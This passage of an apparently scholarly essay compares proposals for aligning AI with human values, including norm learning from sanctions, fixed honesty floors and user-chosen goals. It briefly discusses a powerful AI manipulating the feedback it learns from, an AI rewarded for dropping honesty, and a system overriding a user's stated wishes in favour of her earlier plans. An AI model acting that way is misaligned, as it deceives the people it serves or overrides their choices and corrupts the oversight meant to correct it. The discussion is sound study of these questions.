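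Suppose instead that each kind act used up part of a budget that nobody would replace. The robot's best option each evening might score 9 and 0, and after a month it would have nothing left for helping anyone. A more ruthless robot that saved its budget would eventually help more patients, and the hospital might buy that one instead. The first robot would still refuse to be cruel, which Grietzer thinks is what we would want in abnormal circumstances. But the condition may also fail in ordinary places. In an office where managers dismiss any clerk who reports fraud, honest acts reduce the honesty left there. An AI that those managers reward for fitting in would be under pressure to lose its honesty too.

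Another problem is how to score kindness. Grietzer suggests training a system on scores from a language model, then using the trained system to build a better scorer. Human experts would check that the new scorer captured kindness better than the old one, and developers could repeat the process. This resembles Yudkowsky's sequence of methods, in which each method helps to choose the next, but here real people approve each step, so the process depends on their ability to recognise a better understanding of kindness.

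### A fixed floor or an open end

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, are much more suspicious of existing practices. They cite survey data from Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, where about nine in ten people said that getting a job through personal connections was extremely or quite common. They regard such customs as reasonable responses to bad institutions. But an AI that learned to help people find jobs through connections would strengthen the system that left them with few alternatives.

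Their minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are the same everywhere, and an AI should refuse a request if helping would mean being inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Developers can test each standard without relying on approval. They can score a system's forecasts, see whether its business plans produce working businesses, and check whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities.

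Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want AI to adapt to local language and customs, and to real differences over values, such as how much weight to give family duty. They think this leaves room for most everyday disagreement.

The floor of four requirements rules out less than its proponents suggest. They say that commitments of this kind keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation. But a matchmaking service that pairs people by caste could describe every family accurately, hide nothing, satisfy the parents and break no law. To object to the service, the AI would need a judgement about equality, which none of the four requirements supplies.

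Kazeev and Phan justify the floor partly by what people want from AI when they reflect on it, and also want systems to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. This is the full-information test again, though it is easier to apply to a business plan than to a whole life.

*Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen and colleagues, starts from nearly the opposite worry, that a system could obey every prohibition and still do its users little good. They would have individuals and communities choose the goals and many institutions oversee the systems, because they don't assume that anyone could extrapolate human flourishing to one coherent endpoint.

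Laukkonen and colleagues still separate better wishes from worse ones. They suggest that an AI's memory could give a user's long-term projects priority over impulsive requests. Suppose Ana has asked for help with her singing and wants to be rested for practice, but at midnight she asks for another hour of videos. The system could remind her of her plan. If she repeats the request, it has to decide whether she is being impulsive or has changed her mind. The proposal leaves open when a system may resist what a user says she wants. Ana's earlier consent helps only if she can withdraw it, perhaps even at midnight.

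They also keep some values fixed. They want to anchor AI to values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism, and they accept that when fundamental values conflict, designers have to make a moral choice. If a community wanted an AI to stop its members from hearing other views, this approach would favour the community's opponents.

### Bias towards existing norms

After the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954 that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, many white communities in the South resisted. An AI that learned from approval and disapproval in one of those towns would probably have learned that segregation was appropriate. Black residents who objected could lose their jobs or face violence, so many of them had good reason to keep quiet. A system that learns from sanctions could easily mistake their silence for agreement.

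Leibo and colleagues mention the federal enforcement of desegregation as a case where government power made people obey a law they disliked. Polycentric governance helped desegregation, because a court outside a town could overrule the town, but it also gave segregationists institutions of their own, including state governments. The framework describes this conflict well but doesn't explain why the court should have won.

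Leibo and colleagues could rightly reply that any group that builds fixed values into an AI also has prejudices, but idealisation at least offers a way to correct some of them. White residents who held false beliefs about Black people would have lost those beliefs under full information, whereas a system that only tracked local reactions would have treated the behaviour those beliefs produced as data.

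Practice-based proposals do better when the model learns from criticism of a practice as well as compliance with it. Churches, courts and newspapers gave people in the 1950s standards they could use to argue against segregation, and training on a wide range of writing would have exposed a model to many of those arguments. But designers then have to decide how much weight to give the critics, who may be a small minority of the people affected. Kazeev and Phan raise a similar objection to negotiated norms, which is that a fair procedure may approve harmful values if most of the negotiators hold them.

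### Situations without norms

Suppose a widow asks an AI to talk to her in her dead husband's voice, using recordings and messages he left. No community has long experience of this. Under the appropriateness framework, systems would respond cautiously, people would react, and norms would gradually form. This process seems acceptable because, although a mistake could hurt her badly, she could stop using the system.

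The other proposals offer somewhat more help in advance. Tan and colleagues would have people agree on standards for such systems, though the husband can no longer take part. A thick model of value could draw on what people already care about in wills, private letters and mourning. Kazeev and Phan's honesty requirement would forbid the AI to pretend that the husband is alive, but would seem to allow it to imitate him if his widow knows it is an imitation. Under Grietzer's rule, the AI should be kind, but it would still have to work out whether comforting her this way is kinder than declining.

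So existing practices usually give some guidance on a new situation, but people have to extend them and may do so differently. Waiting for norms to develop is also safe only if nothing irreversible happens first. If an AI had to advise on a permanent change to the human genome, disapproval afterwards would come too late. Under CEV, the AI would at least try to predict what people would think of the change before anyone made it.

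### When AI changes the practice

An AI that learns from a practice may also change it. Suppose office staff prefer emails with a formality of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a new AI writes at 9. Each month, the AI moves halfway towards the staff's standard, and the staff, who read its emails all day, move a tenth of the way towards the AI's.

After one month, the staff are at 6.3 and the AI is at 7.5. After two months, they are at 6.42 and 6.9, and eventually both settle at 6.5. An evaluator who compared them then would find no error, although the staff have moved a sixth of the way towards the AI's original mistake. If each side moved 30 per cent of the way towards the other every month, they would meet in the middle, at 7.5.

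There is some evidence that people pick up habits from AI. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) that speakers in academic talks used words such as "delve" more often after the release of ChatGPT. This is a change in vocabulary rather than values, but people also convey approval and disapproval to each other largely through words.

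Leibo and colleagues recognise that a powerful AI might manipulate the feedback it learns from. They want many separate feedback mechanisms that become stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but they don't yet explain how to build these. They also allow many specialised systems to be built from a single general model, so the systems could all share the same bias, however many communities oversee them. Laukkonen and colleagues report a finding that leading language models give far more uniform answers than human populations do.

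AI's influence on a practice isn't always a fault. Painters and mathematicians change their practices too, but their colleagues can ignore work they find poor. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If a few models write much of what people read, readers may have little independent judgement left with which to reject the models' contributions. Researchers could compare communities that use AI heavily with others that rarely use it. Any difference would show that the practice had changed, but they would still have to judge whether it had improved.

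### What people have tried

| Proposal | Learns from | Aims at | Where idealisation returns | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness framework | Approval and disapproval in context | Living together despite disagreement | Guardrails and limits on customization | Parts, in simulations |
| Negotiated role standards | Agreement among people affected | Doing a social role well | Fair terms of agreement, and the ideal assistant | A research agenda |
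| Thick models of value | Practices, roles and people's stated values | Aligning AI and institutions together | Separating lasting values from passing preferences | A related trial with 500 people |
| Grietzer's rule | Scores for qualities such as kindness | Promoting a quality by acts that have it | Better scorers, approved by experts | Only on paper |
| Fixed floor | Outcomes and other outside checks | Competence within fixed limits | What people want on reflection | Existing tests for some parts |
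| Positive alignment | Goals chosen by users and communities | Flourishing in many forms | Long-term goals over impulses | Related public consultations |

*A Learning Agent That Acquires Social Norms from Public Sanctions in Decentralized Multi-Agent Settings* (2023), by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, used simulations to test whether artificial agents could learn norms from sanctions. Each agent observed every punishment in its group, learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish as the group did. Norms emerged, and under some conditions they helped the agents cooperate. The motive to punish with the group would have supported a harmful norm as readily as a useful one.

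Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which about a thousand people drafted principles for an AI on an online platform. The researchers trained a model on these principles. It showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed equally well on standard tests. OpenAI later surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its published rules for model behaviour where respondents disagreed with them. It rejected some of the public's proposals as too risky, including one to allow customised political content.

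Both projects mainly recorded what people thought at the time. Neither tested whether participants would still endorse the principles after living with the resulting system for several years, or whether using it would change what they endorsed. Nobody seems to have tested Grietzer's rule, although a first experiment could be fairly simple. Researchers could train one model with his limits and another without them, then test whether each would tell a single lie if doing so would lead to much more honesty later.
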